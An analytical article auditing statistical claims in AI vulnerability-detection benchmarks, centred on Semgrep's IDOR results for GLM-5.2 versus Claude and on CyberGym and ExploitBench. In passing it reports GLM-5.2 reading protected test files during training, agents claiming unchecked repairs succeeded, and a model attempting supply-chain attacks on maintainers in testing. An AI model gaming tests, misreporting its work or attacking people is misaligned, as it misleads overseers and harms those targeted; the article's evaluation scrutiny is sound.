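With the large overlap, 12 flaws were found by only one of the two models, and A found ten of them. The chance of two or fewer heads in 12 coin flips is 79/4,096. Doubling it, because D could equally have been ahead, gives a p-value of 0.039, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. With the small overlap, recall is the same but the p-value is 0.18. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the published recall, so testers should publish which flaws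 each model found.

A lead of five flaws can never be significant in this test, because even the most lopsided result, five flaws to none, has a p-value of 0.0625. On a test set with 50 flaws, a ten-point lead in recall is a lead of five flaws, so it can never be significant either.

McNemar's test on the flaws compares only recall. In a labelling test, the same calculation on the safe functions compares false alarms, and the bootstrap described above compares F1 directly. If many flaws come from the same project, McNemar's test will also make the evidence for a gap look stronger than it is.

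### Repeated runs

Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, measured how much one model's results change between runs. Walker works for ZeroPath, a security company whose product is built on language models. Walker gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 435 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul's test pairs, along with their repaired versions, and ran each of four prompt set-ups three times. Walker counted a known flaw as found if the model described it in the vulnerable version and did not report it in the repaired one.

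In the set-up with the highest recall, the model had to justify each finding at length and submit it to a second agent for checking. Recall stayed between 27.6% and 28.7% in the three runs, although the runs found partly different sets of flaws. Only 83 flaws (19.1%) turned up in all three runs, while 160 (36.8%) turned up in at least one. If each of the other 77 had about an even chance of turning up in a given run, the total would typically vary by only four flaws, or one percentage point, because the gains and losses mostly cancel out.

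Every run used the same 435 flaws, so the narrow range between runs understates the margin of error. The Wilson interval for a recall of 28.5% on that many flaws is about 24% to 33%. It is also a mistake to compare one model's combined finds from several runs with another model's finds from a single run, because combining three runs would have raised Opus's recall by eight points over its typical run.

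Scores on smaller tests vary more between runs. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find a known flaw in each of four WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for websites. They tried five prompts on each plugin, giving each model 20 attempts per run, and did three runs. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts in the first run, 35% in the second and 60% in the third. Its rank rose from a tie for fourth in the second run to second place in the third, five percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6.

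Over all three runs, Opus succeeded in 63% of its attempts and MiniMax in 48%. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, 15 at each of only four flaws, one of which no model ever found. More runs would show more precisely how the models do on these plugins, but would add little about how they do on others.

Miller advises averaging each item's results over the runs and calculating the error from those averages, so that repeated attempts do not count as new items. In an example where the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items, a second run cuts the variance of the score by a third. More runs can reduce it by at most two-thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

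### How tuning creates a winner

Many researchers leave a detector's cutoff at a probability of 0.5. In a master's thesis at the University of Otago, *It turns out that ML-based Vulnerability Detection is not solved at all*, Norton (2026) tested seven models on 12 datasets. Choosing the cutoff on validation data, which is separate from the test data, raised F1 in 96.7% of experiments. The average gain for models trained in the standard way was 0.148, more than twice the average advantage of pre-trained models such as CodeBERT over graph neural networks (0.070).

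Under Lipton and colleagues' rule, a detector with accurate probabilities whose best possible F1 is 0.40 should use a cutoff of 0.20, and only a perfect detector should use 0.5.

A company that tunes the cutoff for its own model and leaves its rival's at 0.5 can therefore produce a lead about twice as large as the average difference between the two designs. Detectors A and B could even be the same model at two cutoffs, with B's 15 reports all among A's 100, and A would still score nine points higher on F1.

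A reader cannot correct for this by subtracting a typical gain, because the gains vary widely. *VulnBench* (Norton, Eyers and Liesaputra, 2026), an earlier paper on the same testing framework, tried cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.02. The median gain in F1 was 0.082, but the largest was 0.542. A fair comparison tunes both models in the same way on the same validation data. Tuning on the test set would inflate both scores, possibly by different amounts.

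Most language models in these tests give a verdict without a probability, but a prompt can work like a cutoff. When Walker asked Opus for flaws without requiring evidence, Opus reported flaws in 52% of the repaired functions. Requiring a little evidence for each finding reduced this to 37%, while recall fell only from 27.1% to 25.1%. A tester who writes a careful prompt for one model and a plain one for another could easily mistake the effect of the prompts for a difference between the models.

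Using one prompt for every model can also be unfair. Neef and colleagues found no prompt that was best for all six models. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with the two prompts that named the type of flaw to look for, but the longer of the two was MiniMax's worst prompt. Using one harness or one effort setting for every model can be unfair in the same way, as Semgrep's results suggest for the harness. A tester could give each model the same budget for tuning, or publish the results for every setting.

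### The best of many configurations

Even useless tuning raises a score if the tester reports only the best result. Suppose a model runs ten times on a test with 50 flaws and, as in Walker's least stable set-up, finds about 18% of them, or nine, in some runs but not others. If each of those nine has an even chance of being found in any run, the best of the ten runs will on average find 2.25 more flaws than a typical run, a gain of 4.5 points in recall. If each run used a different prompt, the tester would probably attribute that gain to the prompt used in the best run.

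A rival model run only once would not have had this advantage. As with Yauney and Mimno's prompts, the remedy is to choose each model's best configuration on one set of flaws and report that configuration's score on another.

Comparing many models makes it more likely that some difference will look significant by chance. Nine models form 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. A simple correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of pairs, which here requires a p-value below 0.0014 for each pair.

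*Large language models for vulnerability detection* (Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis, 2026) compared 11 models, all now old, and concluded that none was consistently best across four datasets. But it tested only Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 on all four. The table shows the share of vulnerable samples that each flagged, and the share for which it named the right type of flaw.

| Dataset | Samples | Flagged, Qwen | Flagged, Llama | Right type, Qwen | Right type, Llama |
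|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVDAndro (Android) | 13,750 | 20% | 35% | 23% | 22% |
| Vulcorpus (Android) | 100 | 100% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| IR-Fuzz (smart contracts) | 4,285 | 97% | 99% | 56% | 86% |
| IoTvulCode (connected devices) | 66,699 | 67% | 95% | 24% | 17% |

Llama flagged at least as many samples as Qwen on every dataset, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. When naming the type of flaw, Llama led by 30 points on smart contracts, while Qwen led by about seven on connected devices. With so many samples, chance is unlikely to explain either gap. A statistically significant result on one dataset therefore may not hold for another kind of code.

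Kouliaridis and colleagues tested the other nine models only on Vulcorpus, a test set they built themselves with ten samples for each of ten types of flaw. Code Llama detected 81 of the 100 samples, GPT-4 detected 67 and Llama 2 detected 30. Different models led on different types, but often by only one or two samples out of ten, a difference that luck could easily produce. The nine models averaged 53%, while Qwen and Llama 3.3 both scored 100%. The researchers point out that the two newer models also had a more detailed prompt, so the gap may not be due to the models.

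### Flaws needed to detect a five-point gap

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a given difference between two models. For recall, with one run per model, it becomes

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the true difference in recall and d is the share of flaws that exactly one of the models finds. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from less rounded values. It corresponds to a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The formula assumes that both models are tested on the same flaws and that the flaws are independent.

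The number of vulnerable items needed depends heavily on d. In Walker's least stable set-up, two runs of the same model disagreed on about 12% of the flaws on average, so 20% is a reasonable guess for two different models. With d at 20%, detecting a five-point difference would take about 620 vulnerable items. It would take about 310 if d were 10% and about 930 if d were 30%. If the models had recalls of 50% and 55% and were tested on separate sets of flaws, each set would need about 1,560 items.

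Miller calculates in an example that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, but the answer should be 727. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between two scores, but if the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1/12. Tests of flaw-finding need larger samples than this example suggests, because a model either finds a flaw or misses it, which makes each result noisier than a graded score.

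The table gives the smallest difference in recall that several test sets could detect with 80% probability, again with d at 20%.

| Test set | Vulnerable items | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Invented test set | 50 | 16 points |
| Appen's set | 141 | 10 points |
| DeepsecBench | 231 | 8 points |
| dfbench | 910 | 4 points |

Averaging repeated runs can reduce the number of flaws needed. If 12 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement came from variation between runs, averaging five runs per model would reduce the number from 620 to about 320. The number increases if flaws in the same project are similar. With ten flaws per project and Qiu's ρ of 0.037, it would rise from 620 to about 830, although that ρ comes from repair tasks and may not suit flaw detection.

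A labelling test with a realistic mix of code would need far more functions. If one function in 500 is vulnerable, a test set with 620 flaws needs 310,000 functions in total.

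## A worked audit of the claim that GLM-5.2 beat Claude

Semgrep compared GLM-5.2 with Claude on one type of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), which is a missing check on who may open or change a record. *Semgrep Multimodal Goes Beyond Authentication* (Semgrep, 2026) describes harder cases in which the program checks the wrong thing. Suppose a request includes a project number and a file number. The program confirms that the user belongs to the project, then deletes the file without checking that it is part of that project. An attacker can therefore delete someone else's file by sending its number with the number of their own project. The fix is to look up the file by both numbers.

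To find such a flaw, a detector has to follow the request through several functions to the database and compare the object the check covers with the object the program changes. It also has to work out who should have access, which may not be written in the code. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* therefore treats IDORs as flaws in business logic, unlike SQL injection, in which a user's input becomes part of a database command. A model may be good at finding one type and poor at finding the other, so these results are evidence only about IDORs.

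### The June result

On June 22, Semgrep published F1 scores for ten combinations of a model and a harness, including these six:

| Model | Harness | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep Multimodal | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Semgrep Multimodal | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | Pydantic AI, a simple agent framework | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, probably | 20% |

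The text of the post gives Claude Code a score of 32%, which is not in the table. It may be an average of 37% and 28%, since it is close to their midpoint. GLM-5.2 leads Opus 4.6 by two points, the newer models by eleven, and the unexplained 32% by seven. The post's subtitle names Opus 4.8, but the table combines Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in one row, and Semgrep does not say how it combined them.

GLM-5.2 and Claude also ran in different harnesses. Semgrep's post concludes that GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code "among models given the same minimal prompt and harness", but its table contradicts this, since only the prompt was the same. According to a note left in the table, an employee was assuming that GPT-5.5's harness was Codex. Semgrep does warn readers that this is not a like-for-like comparison of raw model ability.

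Several checks from earlier sections do not apply here, because Semgrep reported ordinary F1 for real IDORs rather than a weighted average, and its search test has no false alarm rate or prevalence to convert. The remaining checks concern the list of known flaws, the matching rule, the harness and the size of the gap.

Semgrep published no precision or recall for these runs, but a rough calculation suggests that GLM-5.2's leads could amount to only two to 11 flaws. If every model had a precision of 80% and the list contained 119 flaws, both plausible from later posts, then an F1 score of 39% corresponds to about 31 flaws found, 37% to 29, 32% to 24 and 28% to 20. By McNemar's test, the lead of seven flaws would be significant only if Claude found at most one flaw that GLM-5.2 missed, and the lead of 11 only if Claude found at most seven such flaws. The two-flaw lead over Opus 4.6 could not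 be significant.

Semgrep ended with the caveat "one task, one dataset, one run" and added that Claude might be better at finding another type of flaw.

### From one test to a national headline

A few days later, the Wall Street Journal ran a headline, which OODA Loop reproduced, saying that China had matched Anthropic. Slashdot's *China's AI Matches Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Causing Worry Over US Restrictions* quotes the story at length. The story's opening sentence limits the claim to "some cybersecurity scenarios". It later cites Semgrep for GLM-5.2 having done better than Opus 4.8 in some benchmark tests, and unnamed researchers for the claim that both models can match Mythos at finding bugs when given further instructions. Like the Journal, the ChinaTechNews rewrite, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), included the limit in its text but not in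 its title.

Semgrep had not tested Mythos by then. It concluded that one open-weight model had caught up on this task under these conditions, and it said explicitly that open-weight models in general had not. But the post's title, *We have Mythos at Home*, suggested a comparison with Mythos that its table could not support.

Critics of the Journal's story objected that many models can recognise a flaw when given the right piece of code and enough attempts. They argued that Mythos stood out because it found flaws at scale without anyone pointing to them, and then combined several into a working attack. They thought neither GLM-5.2 nor Opus 4.8 could do this at anything like the same level of difficulty, although the story put both on a par with Mythos.

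Semgrep's models had to search whole codebases, so the complaint about pointing models to the flawed code does not apply to its test. But Semgrep asked the models only to report flaws, so its test is open to the complaint that models weren't asked to carry out attacks. The test also covered only one type of flaw, which makes it weak evidence for the headline's claim about finding flaws in general.

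### The US government's assessment

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2 on other tasks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out in June. It also concludes that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

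| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that fixes it, and scores how powerful an attack the model can build. CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles. Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by about 17 points on ExploitBench, with standard errors of about one point, and by nine points on CTF-Archive, with standard errors of about three.

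CAISI and Semgrep agree about Opus 4.6, which was only two points behind GLM-5.2 in Semgrep's table. They disagree about the newer American models. GPT-5.5 got about half GLM-5.2's score on Semgrep's IDOR test, but nearly twice its score on both of CAISI's tests. The difference in tasks could explain this, since building an attack on a known flaw takes different skills from noticing a missing check. Safeguards may also have contributed, because CAISI tested versions of the American models with system-level safeguards switched off. Semgrep later suggested that a lack of guardrails probably helps open-weight models do well in cyber tests, but gave no figures for refusals.

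Neither result refutes the other. CAISI's is a much better guide to whether China had "matched Anthropic in cybersecurity", because it covers more of the work of an attack. It points to a lag of about four months behind Anthropic's public models and a larger gap to Mythos.

### Semgrep's audit of its own test

Zhipu AI had disclosed that GLM-5.2 cheated more during training than its predecessor, for example by reading protected test files. A model that cheated on Semgrep's test could score well without understanding the code. In *Grounded or Gamed?* (July 2026), Semgrep reported looking for signs of such cheating. It ran five models five times each on one of its four codebases, the one on which the models had done worst.

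It first repaired the flaws that a model had reported and scanned the code again. The reports disappeared for every model, as expected if the models had been responding to the missing check. It then replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones, which left the flaws in place. Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on this test and GLM-5.2 scored 0.85, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.0. The models almost never flagged safe code that was structured like flawed code.

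Semgrep concluded that no model was gaming the benchmark, and the repaired code is good evidence for that. But the test covers only flaws the models had found, as Semgrep acknowledges, and they found only a handful in this codebase. Semgrep also noticed that the models found every IDOR in the code for downloading files, a textbook example, but missed the same mistake in code that handles documents and prompts. It attributed this to the models having learned the standard pattern, not general reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with its claim elsewhere in the post that none of the models were matching patterns.

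For the claim about Claude, the more important result is how many flaws each model found:

| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 27 flaws found in an average run | 14% | 14% |
| Share found in at least one of five runs | 22% | 15% |
| Consistency between runs (1 is the highest) | 0.63 | 0.95 |

In an average run, each model found about four flaws, so GLM-5.2 had no lead in recall. Over five runs, GLM-5.2 found six different flaws and Opus found four. GLM-5.2 might therefore suit a team that scans repeatedly, while Opus would suit one that needs consistent results. GLM-5.2's inconsistency also makes the June result less reliable, because a single run can easily score well above the model's average. Semgrep did not measure precision in this audit, and it says that recall is higher on its other codebases, so GLM-5.2 may still have had a real lead on those codebases.

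Semgrep also published findings unfavourable to its own product. All five models missed 19 of the 27 flaws, and Semgrep Multimodal found only two of those 19. In a preview of a further test, GLM-5.2's coverage of the same codebase fell from 22% for IDORs to 5.6% for server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker choose requests for a server to send. Semgrep gave no figure for Claude, so the possibility it raised in June remains untested.

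### The same models in later posts

Semgrep has published IDOR scores several times since and describes them as coming from the same benchmark. The June 12 figure below is from *3.5x more true positives* (2026); the July figures are from *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026); the August 14 figures are from *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026); and the August 25 figures are from *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). The figures exclude Semgrep Multimodal's scores.

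| F1 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | – | 21.4% | – |
| June 22 | 39% | 28% (with Opus 4.7) | – |
| July 22 | 34.5% | 34.3% | – |
| August 14 | 26.8% | 23.6% | 65.6% |
| August 25 | 26.8% | 23.6% | 51.0% |

GLM-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.8 every time both appeared, but its lead was 11 points in June, 0.2 in July and 3.2 in August. GLM-5.2's score fell by 12 points over the summer, more than its largest lead. The result also depends on which Claude model GLM-5.2 is compared with. In August, Opus 4.7 scored 36.4% and Opus 5 scored 51.0%, both well above GLM-5.2.

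The July lead is itself doubtful. Semgrep gives GLM-5.2 a precision of 0.863 and a recall of 0.238, but their harmonic mean is 0.373, not the reported F1 of 0.345. Semgrep may have calculated an F1 for each codebase or run and then averaged the results. This gives a lower number than averaging precision and recall first, as Opitz and Burst showed for averages over classes. With an F1 of 0.373, GLM-5.2 would lead Opus 4.8 by about three points.

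The posts also give different numbers of runs. The June 22 post reports one, but three weeks later Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol* (2026) describes "all of our benchmarks" as based on ten runs with review by security researchers. It also reports that the newest frontier models had pulled ahead of GLM-5.2 again, a correction that got far less attention than the June headline.

On August 14, Semgrep found that GLM-5.3 scored three points below GLM-5.2. It warned that IDOR detection is noisy from run to run and promised to run repeated trials before drawing any conclusion. The same caution applies to a three-point lead over Opus 4.8. Eleven days later, GLM-5.3's score was down to 20.0%, and Semgrep cited it as evidence that newer models are not reliably better. However, in Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues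 (2026) credit the same model with building complete attacks on its own.

### Mythos in the August table

The August 25 post was the first to report Mythos's results on the same test. Mythos had a precision of 80.0%, a recall of 13.9% and an F1 of 23.7%. GLM-5.2 had a precision of 82.6% and a recall of 16.0%, so Semgrep called it "more accurate and more thorough".

The test set had 275 human-reviewed labels across four codebases. Of these, 144 marked real IDORs and 131 marked code that might look vulnerable but is not. Accepting all 275 as flaws would give a precision of 0.52 (144/275), a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. No model in the post's tables comes near that F1, but this does not by itself show that they all did worse than guessing.

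That conclusion would be wrong, because the models were given whole codebases and had to find the 275 places themselves. Those places have labels only because someone had already decided they were worth checking, and deciding that is a large part of the work. A fairer guessing baseline would report every address at which the applications accept requests. If there were 3,000 addresses and 144 of them had one flaw each, the F1 would be 0.09. Semgrep does not give the real number of addresses, so the baseline for this test is unknown, though it is surely far below 0.69.

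Mythos and GLM-5.2 did not take the same test, however. Semgrep lists the differences itself:

- **The harness.** Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, Anthropic's own product for scanning code. GLM-5.2 ran with a simple prompt.
- **The instructions.** Claude Security looks for many types of flaw. The other models got a prompt about IDORs that explained what to look for, what to skip and how to investigate. Semgrep had argued in July that results vary wildly when a bare model has to look for everything at once.
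- **The matching rule.** A language model judged whether Mythos's reports matched the labels, while fixed rules decided this for the others. The judge could have been more generous than the rules or stricter.

Semgrep says that the choice of matching rule changed its results enough that it began rerunning the tests. It also states its commercial interest and keeps Semgrep Multimodal out of the main tables. Few companies disclose as much about their own tests. But given these caveats, the claim that GLM-5.2 is more accurate and more thorough is much too strong.

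A closer comparison for Mythos is Opus 4.8, which Semgrep tested in the same Anthropic harness in June. Opus had a precision of 63.6% and a recall of 12.2%, both lower than Mythos's. The June and August runs may have differed in other ways, including the matching rule and, as the next calculation suggests, the list of flaws.

### How many flaws were on the list

According to the August 25 post, GLM-5.2's run cost $4.29 in total, or $0.23 for each real flaw it found. Allowing for rounding, it must have found 19 real flaws. Its recall of 16.0% then means the list contained 119 flaws, and its precision of 82.6% means it made 23 reports. These counts give an F1 of 38/142, or 26.8%, which matches the published score.

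A list of 144 flaws does not fit the figures, because a recall of 16.0% would then mean 23 finds at $0.19 each, and no whole number of reports would give a precision of 82.6%. So GLM-5.2 seems to have found 19 of 119 flaws, while Mythos found 20 of 144. This is inferred from rounded figures, and Semgrep has not confirmed it.

The other rows of the table offer a way to test the inference. The counts below reproduce each model's published precision, recall and F1:

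| Model | Precision | Recall | Correct reports | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% | 20 of 25 | 20 of 144 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% | 19 of 23 | 19 of 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 14.3% | 17 of 25 | 17 of 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% | 28 of 35 | 28 of 119 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8% | 34.5% | 41 of 52 | 41 of 119 |
| Grok 4.6 | 76.7% | 20.0% | 23 of 30 | 23 of 115 |
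| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 24.7% | 21 of 28 | 21 of 85 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% | 13 of 17 | 13 of 34 |

Besides Mythos, the post lists 15 configurations. Nine have a recall that matches a whole number of flaws out of 119, and none has a recall that fits a total of 144. A random recall percentage, rounded to one decimal place, would fit 119 only about 12% of the time, so nine matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The recalls of three versions of Grok fit 115. GLM-5.3's recall fits neither 119 nor 144, perhaps because Semgrep averaged several runs.

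The last two rows are less certain because other counts also fit them. Opus 5 could have found 26 of 68 flaws, for example, instead of 13 of 34. But 34 and 85 add up to 119, as they would if Semgrep had scored Opus 5 on one part of the list and Sol on the rest. Opus 5's higher score from August 14 also fits 20 flaws found out of 34. If that reading is right, Opus 5 found 13 flaws in the later run and Mythos found 20, although Semgrep reports that Opus 5 found 2.75 times as many as Mythos.

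Semgrep's posts on its method don't mention a change in the labels. The June 12 results already fit the shorter lists. The result for Opus 4.8 with a prompt fits 15 of 119, and the result for Semgrep Multimodal with the same model fits 50 of 115. The July 22 post describes each step of a run but doesn't give the number of flaws on the list. The August 25 post calls the set of 275 labels "the standard one we've used across all our benchmarks so far". The most likely explanation is that reviewers added 25 real flaws before scoring Mythos and that Semgrep reused the other models' older scores. If some of the added flaws came from particular tools' reports, the new list would also favour those tools, like any set of pooled labels.

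The ranking of GLM-5.2 and Mythos could reverse if both were scored against the same list of flaws. Suppose the longer list of 144 contains all 119 flaws from the shorter one, and GLM-5.2 made only 23 reports. Nineteen of those matched flaws on the shorter list, so at most four more could match the added flaws. GLM-5.2's recall on the longer list would then be between 13.2% and 16.0%, compared with 13.9% for Mythos. Semgrep could settle this by scoring GLM-5.2's saved reports against the longer list.

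Even at face value, the gap is tiny. On precision, four of GLM-5.2's 23 reports were wrong, against five of Mythos's 25. The 95% intervals for recall run from about 10% to 24% for GLM-5.2 and from 9% to 21% for Mythos. By the same counts, GLM-5.2 found only two more flaws than Opus 4.8, and that lead is the only remaining support in August for the claim that it beat Claude.

### One model in three harnesses

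Semgrep also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses, and Sol's highest recall was 6.5 times its lowest. In the harness with the lowest recall, Sol did worse than Mythos. No two models in the August tables differ by as much, unless one of them is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which made only about nine reports. A seven-point gap between two models in different harnesses, as in the June headline, could easily come from the harnesses alone.

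These results seem to use the longer list. The highest recall Semgrep reports for any harness is 72.2%, which matches 104 of 144 flaws but no whole number out of 119. If that was Sol's best result, its lowest was 16 of 144, a ratio of exactly 6.5. Sol's recall with a simple prompt was 24.7%, apparently on a shorter list, so the change of denominator may also explain part of the difference between harnesses.

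On August 27, Semgrep compared its own product with Mythos on the 275 labels. Semgrep Multimodal had a precision of 57.5%, a recall of 59.9% and an F1 of 57.1%. That F1 is lower than both the precision and the recall, so it is either an average over several runs or codebases, or a mistake. Semgrep also reports that its product found 63 confirmed flaws that Mythos missed, 40 of them in all three runs. But 59.9% of 144 is about 86 flaws, and Mythos found only 20, so Semgrep's product must have found at least 66 that Mythos missed. The gap between 63 and 66 is small and may have an innocent cause, such as counting two labels as one flaw. Semgrep Multimodal's lead over Mythos in recall is still far too large to be due to chance, but the test compares a product built and tuned for this kind of search with a general scanner.

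## What a detection score shows about cyber capability

In August 2026, GLM-5.3 had a lower F1 than its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on Semgrep's IDOR test (20.0% against 26.8%). The same month, Zhipu AI reported that GLM-5.3 had more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the scores as 54.4% and 24.4%. Anyone who judged cyber capability by F1 would have thought GLM-5.3 was the weaker model.

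Getting from "higher F1" to "more capable in cyber operations" takes four premises:

1. A model that labels code well also searches well for flaws.
2. Someone can confirm the flaws it reports.
3. The model can turn confirmed flaws into exploits, meaning working attacks.
4. It can combine exploits into an operation, such as taking over a company's network.

A search test like Semgrep's doesn't need the first premise, but it still needs the other three.

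### From labelling to searching

The same model can look weak in a labelling test and strong in a search test, or the reverse. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged nearly all the safe code in AWS's labelling test as vulnerable but came first in DeepsecBench's search test. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the FreeBSD flaw only when Semgrep showed it the right function.

In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder the task becomes when an agent must find the flaw itself. In the easier setting, the agent received an input that crashes the program, along with the crash log, and only had to write a fix. In the harder setting, it received only the code and had to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it, and fix it without breaking the program's existing tests. Each run was limited to $10 and 90 minutes.

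| Model | Repair only | Find, trigger and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% |

The three older models worked on 615 flaws and the three newer ones on 920. Opus 4.5 was the best of the older models at repairs and the worst at the whole task. The newer models were within about four points of each other on repairs but 28 points apart on the whole task. Repairing a flaw is a different skill from labelling a function, so this evidence against the first premise is indirect. Price also explains part of the gap, since Opus 4.6 succeeded in 62.6% of cases without the $10 limit.

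Agents often found a flaw other than the listed one. Only 22.2% of GPT-5.4's runs also fixed the listed flaw, so its score would have been about a third as high if the test had counted only those runs.

### Confirming a flaw by running the program

Shi and colleagues also saw agents report repairs as successful without having checked them. Some tests run the software instead of relying on a model's claim or a reviewer's opinion.

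The best-known test of this kind is *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which is built from 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. The model receives the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The testers compile the program with extra checks that make it crash when it misuses memory. CyberGym accepts an input only if it crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. The second condition links the crash to the flaw that the patch removed.

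A model that guesses will score close to zero on this test because it has to supply a specific input that triggers a given flaw. A program accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs, and almost none of them trigger that flaw. The model also can't flag everything, as it could on a labelling test with two possible answers. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that automated tools feeding random inputs to programs took a median of 324 days to reveal flaws in projects of this kind.

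The method leaves out a lot:

- **Other types of flaw.** CyberGym covers memory errors, mainly in C and C++. A missing permission check, such as an IDOR, does not crash anything.
- **Most of the search.** The description gives the flaw's approximate location and cause. When Wang and colleagues withheld it, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%.
- **False alarms.** Every program contains the flaw that its description mentions, and failed attempts cost nothing. The score therefore says nothing about how a model behaves on sound code.
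- **Unexpected finds.** In 759 cases, a model's input also crashed the patched program, which counts as a failure. Some of these "failures" led to nine previously unknown flaws and 18 incomplete patches.

The assumption that someone can confirm a reported flaw is safest for memory errors, because a computer can check them with little computation. Confirming a logic flaw usually requires a person or another agent to attack the application and judge the result.

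### Close scores near a ceiling

In 2025 the best CyberGym score was 22%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 flaws. By August 2026, according to Zhipu AI's tests, three models were above 83%:

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol amounts to about 14 flaws if each model attempted all 1,507. If the two models had different results on 10% of the flaws, then by Miller's formula a test of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 2.3 points or more.

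A larger test of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the models are already close to the highest realistic score. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treated 95% as a perfect score, and it suspects that the real maximum is lower. It also cites Anthropic's finding that leading models produce a crash in more than 95% of the tasks when any flaw counts. Many of the remaining failures are therefore probably crashes caused by the wrong flaw. Among models near the top, the ranking may depend more on how they interpret vague descriptions than on their skill.

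Models of very different strength can get almost the same score on a benchmark. Mythos 5 and GLM-5.3 are less than a point apart on CyberGym but almost 24 points apart on ExploitBench. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines many cyber tests, and puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI figures reported by Goryachev (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Because scores can't exceed 100%, the test can still show that a weaker model is behind, but not how far ahead a stronger one is.

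### From a flaw to an exploit

A crash proves that a flaw exists, but not that an attacker could gain anything from it. ExploitBench measures the difference with a ladder of 16 capabilities for each of 41 flaws, from reaching and triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the tested models available in May could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model run in the standard harness reached it on any. A test that stopped at confirming flaws would have missed the most important difference between these models.

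ExploitBench percentages also need careful interpretation because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in Zhipu AI's tests. When the US and UK institutes tested it in July, it did not reach the highest step on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20.

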